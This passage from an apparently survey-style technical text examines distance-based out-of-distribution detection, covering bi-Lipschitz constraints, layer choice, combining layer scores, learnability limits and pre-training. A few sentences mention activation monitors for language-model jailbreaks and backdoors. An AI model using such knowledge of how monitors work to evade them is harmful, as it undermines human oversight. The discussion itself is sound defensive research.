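The comparisons that seem to show the largest benefit from the constraint also change the network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) report that one Gaussian-process method improved from 0.498 to 0.959 with the constraint. But the constrained version used a Wide ResNet, while the unconstrained one used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections. Mukhoti and colleagues also altered their networks' shortcut connections and activation functions to make the networks more sensitive to the input. They acknowledge that residual connections alone may explain part of DDU's performance.

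Liu and colleagues' test is cleaner because they added each part of SNGP separately. The third column is for BERT, a pre-trained language model they fine-tuned to sort chatbot requests into 150 kinds. They treated requests of other kinds as anomalies.

| Version | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-100, house numbers | BERT, other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.799 | 0.897 |
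| Spectral normalisation only | 0.945 | 0.798 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.964 | 0.835 | 0.941 |
| Both | 0.960 | 0.846 | 0.969 |

On images, almost all the improvement came from the Gaussian process. Spectral normalisation added 0.011 on CIFAR-100, which is less than the variation of about 0.02 between training runs. On BERT, spectral normalisation made a clear difference. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes SNGP as one of the strongest single-model methods and credits the combination of its two parts, but the image results support only the contribution of the Gaussian process.

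Later experiments gave similar results. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against collapse to residual connections, and finds that the added constraint helped on simple tasks but not significantly on complex ones. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to train properly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes this to the gradient penalty. DUQ did train when spectral normalisation replaced the penalty, though less stably than DDU. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) reports a more favourable result. Building both bounds into the network's design improved DUQ's detection on clothing images, though this is a small problem.

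### Criticism from Postels and colleagues

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether the scores also predict a classifier's errors. They corrupted CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and similar effects, and measured how well each score separated wrong predictions from right ones. The AUROC was 0.850 for an ensemble, 0.833 for SNGP, 0.782 for softmax entropy, 0.773 for DUQ and 0.673 for DDU. In simulated driving scenes with changing daylight and rain, DDU's AUROC was 0.467, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

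This is a serious problem for using distance to estimate error. It is less damaging for anomaly detection, where Postels and colleagues found the methods competitive, because a blurry photo of a dog can be unusual and still easy to classify. Mukhoti and colleagues had already argued that one density model generally can't serve both purposes. Their method, DDU, uses density to check whether an input is familiar, and only then uses softmax entropy to check whether its class is ambiguous.

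Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraint and found that it had no strong relation to either detection or the ranking of errors. If preserving distances were the main reason these methods work, a stronger constraint should help, at least until it reduces accuracy. They suspect the methods preserve the wrong distance.

### Which distance is worth preserving?

For images, the constraint normally applies to the distance between two images' pixel values. Moving a photograph of a cat one pixel to the left can change thousands of these values without changing the content. A good classifier should be insensitive to that shift, but a strict lower bound would force its activations to change. Preserving pixel distances may therefore keep the information that makes raw inputs unsuitable for detection.

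Liu and colleagues recognise this difficulty. The relevant distance is one of meaning, which can be much smaller than the surface distance, as with noise in an image, or much larger, as when someone adds "not" to a sentence. They argue that spectral normalisation can still help and point to their results on images and text. They also suggest data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its inputs so that it learns which changes to ignore. Augmentation works only for changes that someone thought to include, but it raised the AUROC of the version with only a Gaussian process from 0.964 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Adding spectral normalisation brought no further gain (0.976).

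Tightening the upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant can make collapse worse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* points out that a smaller constant concentrates the network's outputs more tightly around their mean, which brings the outputs for dissimilar inputs closer together as well as those for similar ones.

### When neural collapse helps

Neural collapse, the shrinking of each class's activations towards their mean, differs from feature collapse but can contribute to it. Whether it does depends on how far anomalies also move towards the mean. Suppose a class's activations have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, an anomaly lies 2 units from the mean, and training then reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. If the anomaly stays where it was, it is now 20 standard deviations from the mean and easy to detect. If it moves to 0.2 units from the mean, it is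 still 2 standard deviations away and no easier to detect than before. If it moves to 0.05 units, it looks more typical than most members of the class.

Near-OOD inputs tend to move with a class as training pulls it together, because they share many of the features that drive this movement, while far-OOD inputs share few of them and are less likely to move. This may be why Ren and colleagues saw the ordinary Mahalanobis distance get worse at detecting unfamiliar DNA as their classifier became more accurate. MahaVar and NECO, by contrast, use the regular arrangement of classes that neural collapse produces.

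A bi-Lipschitz network can't undergo complete neural collapse, because two different images of the same class must keep some distance between their activations. But with a lower bound of a ten-billionth, the required distance is too small to make a practical difference.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) treats the degree of collapse as adjustable, with the aim of both detecting anomalies and reusing the network on new tasks. These aims can conflict because a new task may depend on differences within a class that are irrelevant to the original labels.

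Tighter classes don't necessarily improve detection. Wang and Xiao (2026) show this for a related procedure in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They left the classifier unchanged and moved each new activation towards the regions occupied by the known classes. If the move lowers a normal input's anomaly score from 3 to 2 and an anomalous input's score from 4 to 1.5, both inputs look more normal, but they are now in the wrong order. Wang and Xiao prove that the change in AUROC equals the share of normal-anomalous pairs whose order the move corrects minus the share whose correct order it reverses. One of their rules improved AUROC on held-out data but consistently reduced it on the benchmarks they then tested. The same formula applies when training moves the activations.

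### Large pre-trained models

The BERT result is encouraging for language models, since a single network with SNGP scored 0.969, slightly above an ensemble's 0.964. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and the task was to recognise unfamiliar requests to a chatbot, not jailbreaks or misbehaviour. Larger language models also have residual connections, but their attention layers multiply activations by one another, so limiting the weight matrices alone doesn't bound how much a block can stretch distances.

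All three methods also change how a network trains, so they are of little use to someone who can only monitor a finished model. Pre-training on varied data may provide some of the same benefit, because the network learns many features that the final task doesn't need. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that contrastive training on very large datasets could produce suitable activations without spectral normalisation. Ren and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the ordinary Mahalanobis distance worked well on their pre-trained vision transformer after fine-tuning.

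## Which kinds of shift each layer reveals

Most of the detectors described so far use a single layer, usually one near the output. They may miss an anomaly that would be easy to detect a few layers earlier, so the choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of distance measure.

### What the layers encode

In an image network, the first layers compute edges, colours and simple textures. Middle layers combine these into patterns and parts of objects, and the last layers compute the features that separate the training classes. This suggests that distances should respond to noise, blur or a new camera in early layers and to unfamiliar content in late layers.

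This prediction is less secure for content than for style. Each layer is a function of the one before, so a late layer can't contain information about the input that the early layers lack. Unfamiliar content must therefore leave some trace in early activations too, though a simple distance may not detect it. Information about style can disappear on the way to the output, because a classifier that ignores lighting and noise usually makes fewer mistakes, but the network may not discard all of it.

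### Squares, rings and pacemakers

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) measured the Mahalanobis distance after every operation of an image classifier. They trained a ResNet18 to tell two conditions apart in chest X-rays, then added artefacts at random positions to held-out scans. Grey squares covering 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image were easiest to detect in the earlier layers and hard to detect in the last hidden layer. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. Weighting the layers to best detect one artefact made detection of the other worse.

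They also tested two real shifts. For the first, they labelled half of the frontal scans in the dataset by hand, trained networks on scans of patients without support devices, and used scans with pacemakers as anomalies. For the second, they trained on men's scans and used women's scans as anomalies. The network's task in both cases was to detect fluid around the lungs. The table gives AUROC for two architectures.

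| Score | Pacemakers, ResNet18 | Pacemakers, VGG16 | Women, ResNet18 | Women, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.566 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.751 | 0.764 | 0.722 | 0.763 |

In ResNet18, the best layer was operation 51 for pacemakers and operation 44 for women's scans. In VGG16, the best layers were operations 40 and 43 respectively, so the order of the two reversed. Distances also generally worked better just after a ReLU than just before it.

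These results support the prediction only in part. The squares fit it, but the ring, which also has no medical content, was easiest to detect at a different layer. The change of sex is a covariate shift because it leaves the diagnosis categories unchanged, yet it was easiest to detect at fairly deep layers. The poor results in the last hidden layer are less surprising, since a network trained to detect fluid doesn't need to represent a pacemaker. Anthony and Kamnitsas chose the best layer using the anomalies themselves, so 0.751 is what an engineer could reach with a lucky choice of layer.

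### Other networks

*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) makes a similar comparison with a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. It uses the energy score rather than a distance, and computes it from each layer's activations instead of the logits. Early layers detected corrupted images well, while the best layers for detecting new classes tended to be later. For Gaussian noise, AUROC was 0.997 at the best hidden layer and 0.844 at the output. For a change in brightness, it was 0.830 and 0.565. The gap was much smaller for the new classes of CIFAR-100, at 0.882 and 0.864.

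This is the clearest support for the prediction, though the figures overstate how well the hidden layers detect anomalies. Guglielmo and Masana used knowledge of the anomalies to choose the best layer. They also used it to choose whether high or low energy indicated an anomaly, because anomalies had lower energy than normal images in some layers and higher energy in others.

The pattern is less regular in vision transformers. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, a transformer's best hidden layer did worse than the output on near-OOD images (0.794 against 0.909) but better on far-OOD ones (0.961 against 0.939). With ImageNet as normal data, the best hidden layer did better on both. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations inside pretrained vision transformers. Deeper layers became less useful as the images differed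 more from the pretraining data. The best activations came from inside the feedforward part of a block when the shift was large, and from the normalised output of the attention part when it was small. These results are for classification rather than detection, but they suggest that the position within a transformer block matters as well as the choice of layer.

For language models, the analogous guess is that early layers reflect wording and spelling, middle layers reflect meaning, and the last layers reflect the choice of the next token. Researchers have done little to test whether distances follow this pattern. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* fits a Mahalanobis distance and a local outlier factor separately at each layer. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) monitors every layer because backdoors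 show up at different depths in different model families. Neither paper makes a controlled comparison between shifts in style and shifts in content.

### Should a detector flag a blurred dog?

If an early layer reliably detects blur, its usefulness depends on whether a blurred photograph of a dog should count as anomalous, and researchers disagree about this. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) distinguishes work that treats all covariate-shifted images as normal from work that treats them all as OOD. Averly and Chao later proposed sorting these images by whether the model in question classifies them correctly.

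Zhang and colleagues defend the first position. They point out that a blurred dog is still a dog, and argue that refusing to classify flagged images wastes whatever robustness the classifier has. Li and colleagues add that engineers deliberately build networks whose predictions don't change under such shifts, so using those predictions to detect the shifts works against the design.

By contrast, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should catch covariate shifts because these can make a network's output unreliable, and there is good evidence that such shifts do. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested skin-lesion classifiers on images with ink marks and found that accuracy fell by 20 percentage points with purple ink and by 9 with black.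 In Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, accuracy is 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet images and 54.4% once the shifted ones are included, so a detector that accepts all of these images accepts many that the classifier gets wrong.

In the ink example, the result also depends on the layer. Red ink, which resembles the lesions, was easier to detect than black ink in most layers, but black ink was easier to detect in some. Anthony and colleagues attribute the difference to colour changes that lie mostly along high-variance directions, which the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to. An engineer who tested only one layer with one colour of ink could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the layer and the colour.

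### Full-spectrum detection

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) present a test in which familiar content in a changed style counts as normal and only new content counts as anomalous. In one of their benchmarks, a network learns handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. House numbers and digits from another handwriting collection also count as normal, while letters count as anomalous.

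Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.888 on the letters in the ordinary test and 0.325 in the full-spectrum one. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.791 in the full-spectrum test, although Yang and colleagues had tuned it on 1,000 images of letters. They also fitted a density model to the means and standard deviations of the first layer's feature maps, which capture style and almost no content. This model scored 0.998 on the letters in the ordinary test, higher than every established method they tried. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on the ordinary test without recognising new content.

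Their own score uses the first layer to cancel style out of the last:

$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{first}}(x) - \log p_{\text{last}}(x),$$

where the two densities describe the first layer's statistics and the last layer's activations. Suppose an ordinary digit has log densities of −2 in the first layer and −10 in the last, which gives a score of 8. A digit in a strange style might have −12 and −20, and its score is still 8. A letter in the usual style might have −2 and −20, which gives 18. The subtraction assumes that style and content vary independently.

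This raised AUROC on the letters to 0.967, but an anomaly that is unusual in both respects can go undetected. In a benchmark with chest X-rays as normal data, the score detected CT scans almost perfectly (0.995), but it barely separated CIFAR-10 photographs from the X-rays (0.525, compared with 0.771 for the Mahalanobis distance).

Existing detectors show the same weakness on larger benchmarks. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most methods when shifted images were added to the normal data. Training on altered copies of images helped somewhat.

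### New content without a new style

The full-spectrum test adds style changes to the normal data, while *ImageNet-OOD* is designed to remove them from the anomalies. Its researchers drew candidate images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, so that both sets came from the same collection process. They dropped every class above or below a known class in the label hierarchy, since an image labeled "frozen dessert" may show ice cream, which is a known class. They also dropped all organisms, whose labels overlap in messy ways, and then spent 26 hours checking classes and images by eye. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

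The table gives average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks. In the first two columns, the anomalies are inputs from new classes, and the normal data are either ordinary photographs or sketches of known classes. In the last column, the normal data are ordinary photographs that the network classifies correctly, and the anomalies are inputs it misclassifies and inputs from new classes.

| Score | New classes against photographs | New classes against sketches | Mistakes and new classes |
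|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.869 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.318 | 0.825 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.307 | 0.659 |
| k-th neighbour | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.550 |

Simple confidence matched or beat the other three scores in every column. The second column is the strongest evidence against the prediction about layers. The Mahalanobis and neighbour scores came from the second-to-last layer, which should respond mainly to content, yet by these scores a sketch of a familiar object was usually more anomalous than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. Late layers evidently retain a lot of information about style. However, these results came from the original scores on ordinary convolutional networks, and both Mahalanobis++ and large-scale pre-training have improved on such results elsewhere.

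Some of the sensitivity to style doesn't come from training. Detectors using five networks with random weights still scored blurred images as more anomalous than normal ones, and noisy images as less anomalous. They did no better than chance on the new classes, as expected.

Distance is worse than confidence at catching a model's mistakes, but better at detecting anomalous inputs. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) used an early-layer Mahalanobis distance to find rulers in skin images and annotations in breast ultrasound scans. The AUROCs below are for a ResNet18.

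| Score | Finding rulers | Finding errors, skin | Finding annotations | Finding errors, breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |

Artefacts sometimes raised the network's confidence, and digitally removing them showed that some diagnoses were correct only because of the artefact. A confidence check alone accepts such images. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend applying a confidence check and a distance check in turn, much as DDU does. The accepted images then had fewer artefacts and more accurate predictions, but more images were rejected, so someone has to be available to handle those.

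### Combining layers

No single layer suits every shift, so it makes sense to use several. The simplest way is to add up their distances, but squared Mahalanobis distances grow with the number of dimensions, so wide layers dominate the sum. Including a bad layer can also make detection worse. In the pacemaker test with ResNet18, a plain sum scored 0.645, and leaving out the last hidden layer raised the score to 0.714.

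Learned weights, as in Lee and colleagues' method, can suppress bad layers, but they need examples of anomalies and may fit only those. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the multi-layer version had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.604 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.842 for the single-layer version. Choosing a subset of layers carries a similar risk. *TrajGuard* (2026) selects eight layers of a language model using a held-out set of jailbreaks. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) selects image layers by entropy and reports that the best combination differs between domains.

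A standardised sum needs only normal data. If m_ℓ and s_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of layer ℓ's score on normal inputs, it is

$$S(x) = \sum_\ell t_\ell, \qquad t_\ell = \frac{S_\ell(x)-m_\ell}{s_\ell}.$$

Every layer now has the same influence, including the useless ones. If we take the maximum of the t_ℓ instead, a single layer can trigger an alarm. The better choice depends on how the anomaly is spread across layers. Suppose there are 25 layers whose standardised scores are independent and Gaussian, and we set each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate.

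| Anomaly | Recall of the sum | Recall of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One layer raised by 6 | 13% | 99.6% |
| Every layer raised by 1 | 99.6% | 21% |

The maximum also needs its own threshold. If each of the 25 layers had a 1% false alarm rate, about 22% of normal inputs would set off at least one. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the maximum in a related way, with a separate Gaussian for each token position in the last layer.

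Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) divided the network into four stretches, added the standardised scores within each, and kept four separate detectors. An image counted as anomalous if any of the four flagged it. For pacemakers in ResNet18, the detector for the last stretch scored 0.761, slightly above the best single layer. With thresholds tuned on both pacemakers and women's scans, the four detectors together reached a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of normal scans passed) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for tuned layer weights. They present this as an upper bound, because those anomalies wouldn't be available for tuning in practice.

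Real layer scores are not independent, since neighbouring layers compute similar things. A second Gaussian, fitted to the layer scores of normal inputs, takes this into account:

$$S(x) = t^\top R^{-1} t,$$

where t lists the standardised scores and R is their covariance matrix. If two layers have a correlation of 0.9, scores of 2 and 2 give 4.2, while scores of 2 and −2 give 80. The detector thus picks up disagreement between layers that normally agree. It needs enough normal data to estimate R, and it can flag an input merely because some layer finds it unusually typical. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* takes this approach, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to stabilise R.

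Guglielmo and Masana tried a version that fits one Gaussian per class to their energy scores. It beat the output's energy on house numbers (0.943 against 0.918) and textures (0.933 against 0.895), but did worse on near-OOD images (0.665 against 0.876). A nearest-neighbour score over the same layer energies did better than the Gaussians on near-OOD images, at 0.851, but it didn't beat the output's energy on average either.

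## What features learned from normal data cannot show

Combining layers gives a detector more activations, but they all come from the same network, usually one trained only on the normal classes. Li and colleagues argue that such a network is unsuited to detecting unfamiliar content, and that a better score can't fix this. The engineer wants to know whether an input came from a different source, but a distance score only measures whether its activations lie far from those of the training data.

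### Overlapping activations and unknown directions

One of the two main causes of the errors is that normal and anomalous activations may overlap. In one case of feature collapse, Li and colleagues' classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks produced overlapping activations for cats and dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance barely beat chance.

The other cause is that a useful difference may exist in only a few directions. The full Mahalanobis distance can then miss it, and nothing in the normal data indicates which directions to use.

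To measure this effect, Li and colleagues applied PCA to normal and OOD activations together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number worked best for each OOD dataset. Across four ImageNet classifiers, this raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one kind of anomaly were bad for others. In a small vision transformer, the 32 components chosen for the new classes of *ImageNet-OOD* made detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals much worse.

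The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also designed to give uninformative directions less weight, but they use only normal data to do so. With the two vision transformers, they detected the new classes little or no better than the plain distance did.

Describing the normal data more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues took the Gaussians fitted to a ResNet-50's activations and gradually replaced their covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Detection of the new classes steadily improved, even though the Gaussians matched the normal data less and less closely.

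### A classifier that has seen the anomalies

To estimate how much of the error comes from overlap, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of both normal and OOD activations, then tested it on new examples from the same two sources. Ordinary detectors have no labelled OOD examples to learn from, so the researchers treat the oracle's AUROC as an estimate of the best that any score could achieve on the same activations. They call the gap between this AUROC and a perfect one irreducible error.

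Suppose the oracle scores 0.93, the Mahalanobis distance with the best components scores 0.90, and the ordinary distance scores 0.78. Of the ordinary distance's shortfall from a perfect score of 1, overlap accounts for 0.07, irrelevant directions for 0.12, and other causes for the remaining 0.03. In the two vision transformers, the activations contained most of the information needed, but the detector couldn't use it. Irrelevant directions explained nearly the whole gap between the ordinary distance and the oracle.

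The oracle is linear, so a nonlinear detector can outperform it. Suppose normal activations follow a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, and anomalies have the same mean but twice the variance. A linear classifier can't do better than 0.5, while distance from the mean scores above 0.99. The true limit is set by the likelihood ratio, which is rarely linear. This may not matter much in practice, because the best of six common detectors consistently scored below the oracle when Li and colleagues compared models of different sizes.

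The bound also applies to only one layer, so normal and anomalous inputs whose activations overlap near the output may still be separable in an earlier layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas, for example, detected pacemakers much better in an earlier layer than in the last hidden one.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with different features, 77 numbers that mostly describe how a network's activations change when some of its attention heads are switched off. When memos were the unfamiliar class in a document classifier, a Gaussian fitted to normal data had an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.985 for a linear classifier trained with labelled memos. For scientific documents, the figures were 0.818 and 0.959.

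The oracle classifier is trained on the anomalies it will face, which gives it an advantage over any detector that hasn't seen them, however good the features are. These gaps therefore reflect the value of knowing the anomalies in advance as well as the shortcomings of distance scores.

### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied mathematically whether a better algorithm could make up for not knowing the anomalies. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough normal data, can get as close as we like to the lowest error that any detector in a chosen family can reach. The same algorithm must do this for every pairing of normal and anomalous data under consideration.

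For a detector h that only sorts inputs into normal and anomalous, let F(h) be its false alarm rate and M(h) the share of anomalies it misses. If a share α of all inputs are anomalous, its total error is

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)F(h) + \alpha M(h).$$

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if, for every α,

$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h F(h) + \alpha\inf_h M(h),$$

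where inf denotes the lowest value that detectors in the family can reach or approach. In other words, one detector must come as close as possible to the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate at the same time.

This condition fails when normal and anomalous inputs overlap. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and anomalies between 1 and 3. A detector that flags nothing has no false alarms, and one that flags everything has no misses, so the right-hand side is zero. But both kinds of input occur between 1 and 2, so any detector makes errors there. If it passes the whole interval, it misses half the anomalies, and if it flags the whole interval, it raises false alarms on half the normal inputs.

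| Share of anomalies | Error if it passes 1 to 2 | Error if it flags 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The better choice depends on α, but the training data look the same whatever α is. An algorithm that sees only normal data therefore can't approach the lowest error in both cases.

The same difficulty arises with AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on α. An extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results for AUROC. In the example, the input 1.5 should score higher than 0.5 if anomalies lie between 1 and 3, but lower if they lie between −1 and 1. We can't determine from the normal data which is true. Li and colleagues had the same difficulty when the best components for one OOD dataset failed on others.

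Even when normal and anomalous inputs don't overlap, a finite sample of normal data leaves gaps, and an input in a gap might be an anomaly or a normal input that the sample missed. For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible images of CIFAR-10's size has about 7,400 digits.

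"Not learnable" means that every algorithm fails on at least some of the allowed cases, though it may do well on others. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap between normal and anomalous data isn't enough to make detection learnable, even with no advance limit on how much normal data the algorithm may use. But they prove that detection is learnable if all anomalies lie more than some known distance τ from the normal region. Their general procedure then becomes a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1, which passes an input if it lies within τ of a reference input and flags it otherwise. It never misses an anomaly, and its false alarm rate falls towards zero as the reference set grows.

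The result firmly justifies distance detectors when two demanding conditions hold. First, the gap must exist in the space where the detector measures distance, and there was no such gap between the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' example. Second, the reference set must be large enough to cover the normal region. Covering a 20-dimensional cube with sides of 10τ, for example, takes more than 10²⁰ balls of radius τ. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data are better behaved than the theory's worst cases.

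### Broader pre-training

The most successful reply to Li and colleagues has been to use networks trained on much more than the normal classes. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned a vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, on CIFAR-100. With the Mahalanobis distance, it detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. The researchers estimated human performance, also 0.96, by trying the task themselves.

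More recent models do well without fine-tuning. Barkley and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to the activations of DINOv3, a family of image models pre-trained without labels. The table gives AUROC for three model sizes on near-OOD tests. SSB-hard is another set of images chosen to resemble ImageNet's classes.

| Normal data, anomalies | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
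| ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200, NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

On text, the same approach worked better with a larger model. Its AUROC for recognising unfamiliar requests to a chatbot rose from 0.856 with a Qwen3 language model of 0.6 billion parameters to 0.903 with one of 4 billion.

These gains fit Li and colleagues' diagnosis, because a network trained on varied data has to learn features that the normal classes alone don't require. Training further on the normal classes may remove some of those features. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, on ImageNet-1K made detection worse on three of four OOD datasets. Fine-tuning had greatly improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance on Ren and colleagues' vision transformer, so the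 effect of fine-tuning depends on the model and the test.

Li and colleagues accept that scale helps but doubt that it removes the problem. Even the largest DINOv2 model had over 5% irreducible error on the new classes of *ImageNet-OOD*, and the error from overlap fell only slowly as models grew. With that model, the best detector also performed well below the oracle. Li and colleagues find that much of this gap would close if the detector were given the right directions, so larger models haven't removed that source of error either.

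Pre-training data may also include the anomalies. ImageNet-21K contains the images in *ImageNet-OOD*, and Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply for models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, while accuracy on normal images changed little. Fort and colleagues' result has a similar weakness, since ImageNet-21K also contains dogs, ships and airplanes, which are CIFAR-10 classes. When they compared models of about equal accuracy, the one pre-trained with ImageNet-21K's labels scored 0.931 and one pre-trained without labels scored 0.888. Pre-training on labels for the unfamiliar classes may explain part of that difference.

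*Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) separates inputs outside the normal classes by whether the pre-training data contained similar examples. Good results on inputs with similar examples are valuable because such inputs are common in practice, but they are weak evidence that the detector would catch inputs that were also absent from the pre-training data.

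### Adding the classifier's confidence

A detector can also combine distance with confidence. Li and colleagues tested this by adding the normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores. The sum helped some models detect textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or the new classes. ViM didn't consistently beat simpler detectors either.

Confidence scores also fail on some inputs. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes a classifier uncertain even though the images are normal. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as normal data, confidence scores separated them from the new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, classifiers were often confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class. And if two inputs have the same last-layer activation, they also have the same logits, so adding confidence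 can't separate them.

### Examples of expected anomalies

An engineer who has some idea of what will go wrong can train on examples of it. In outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, a classifier with K classes learns to be uncertain about a set of known outliers. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x)\Big],$$

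where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, y is the correct class and w sets the weight of the outliers. With ten classes, an outlier adds 2.30 to the second average if every class gets a probability of 10%. If one class gets 91% and the others 1% each, it adds 4.15. Training therefore pushes outliers towards equal probabilities.

The benefit of training with outliers depends on which outliers are used. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with three kinds of outliers and tested them on an independent image dataset. Artificial images made to resemble CIFAR-100 helped most, followed by CIFAR-10 images, then house numbers. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most unfamiliar content, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs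 used as outliers. It also cut accuracy on familiar objects in a changed style or quality by more than 10%, evidently because the classifier had learned to be uncertain about unusual images.

An alternative is to add an extra class for anomalies. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the normal classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of anomalies. It classified bottles and cans as anomalies, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the normal classes.

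A few examples can be enough if they match the anomalies to be detected. Fort and colleagues kept their fine-tuned transformer fixed and trained a linear classifier on its activations, using CIFAR-100 images and a few images from each CIFAR-10 class. AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images rose to 0.987 with one example per class and 0.995 with ten. They also tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, using only the class names. Its AUROC on the same task was 0.695 with the CIFAR-100 names alone and 0.947 with the CIFAR-10 names added.

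These results show that the activations already held a lot of information and that a detector needs little help to use it. They don't show that the detector would work on other classes, because the examples and names came from the same classes as the test images. This may not matter for a hospital that wants to catch scans with pacemakers, but it matters more for a self-driving car because, as Li and colleagues point out, the anomalies differ each time.

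### Limits of principle and limits of present tests

Better models would not remove some of these limits. If two inputs have the same activation, no score based on that activation can separate them. If the same normal data could come with different anomalies, no detector fitted only to the normal data can be the best choice in every case. This second limit applies however the network learned its features, so it isn't specific to classifiers. Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but by Bayes' rule this requires an assumption about what that distribution looks like.

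What counts as different is also partly a choice. Li and colleagues imagine normal data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each breed of dog is about 100 times rarer than each breed of cat. A detector that models individual breeds would treat any dog as far more unusual than any cat, which doesn't help someone looking for other species.

The size of the reported errors depends on the models and tests. The near-chance result on dogs comes from a small network with three classes, and DINOv2's 5% irreducible error comes from one layer and a linear oracle. Test design can also make a working detector appear to fail. Balachandran's detector at first scored 0.326 on memos because both the network's training data and the reference set included memos. After Balachandran removed memos from both and retrained the network, the same method scored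 0.911.

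## Whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold

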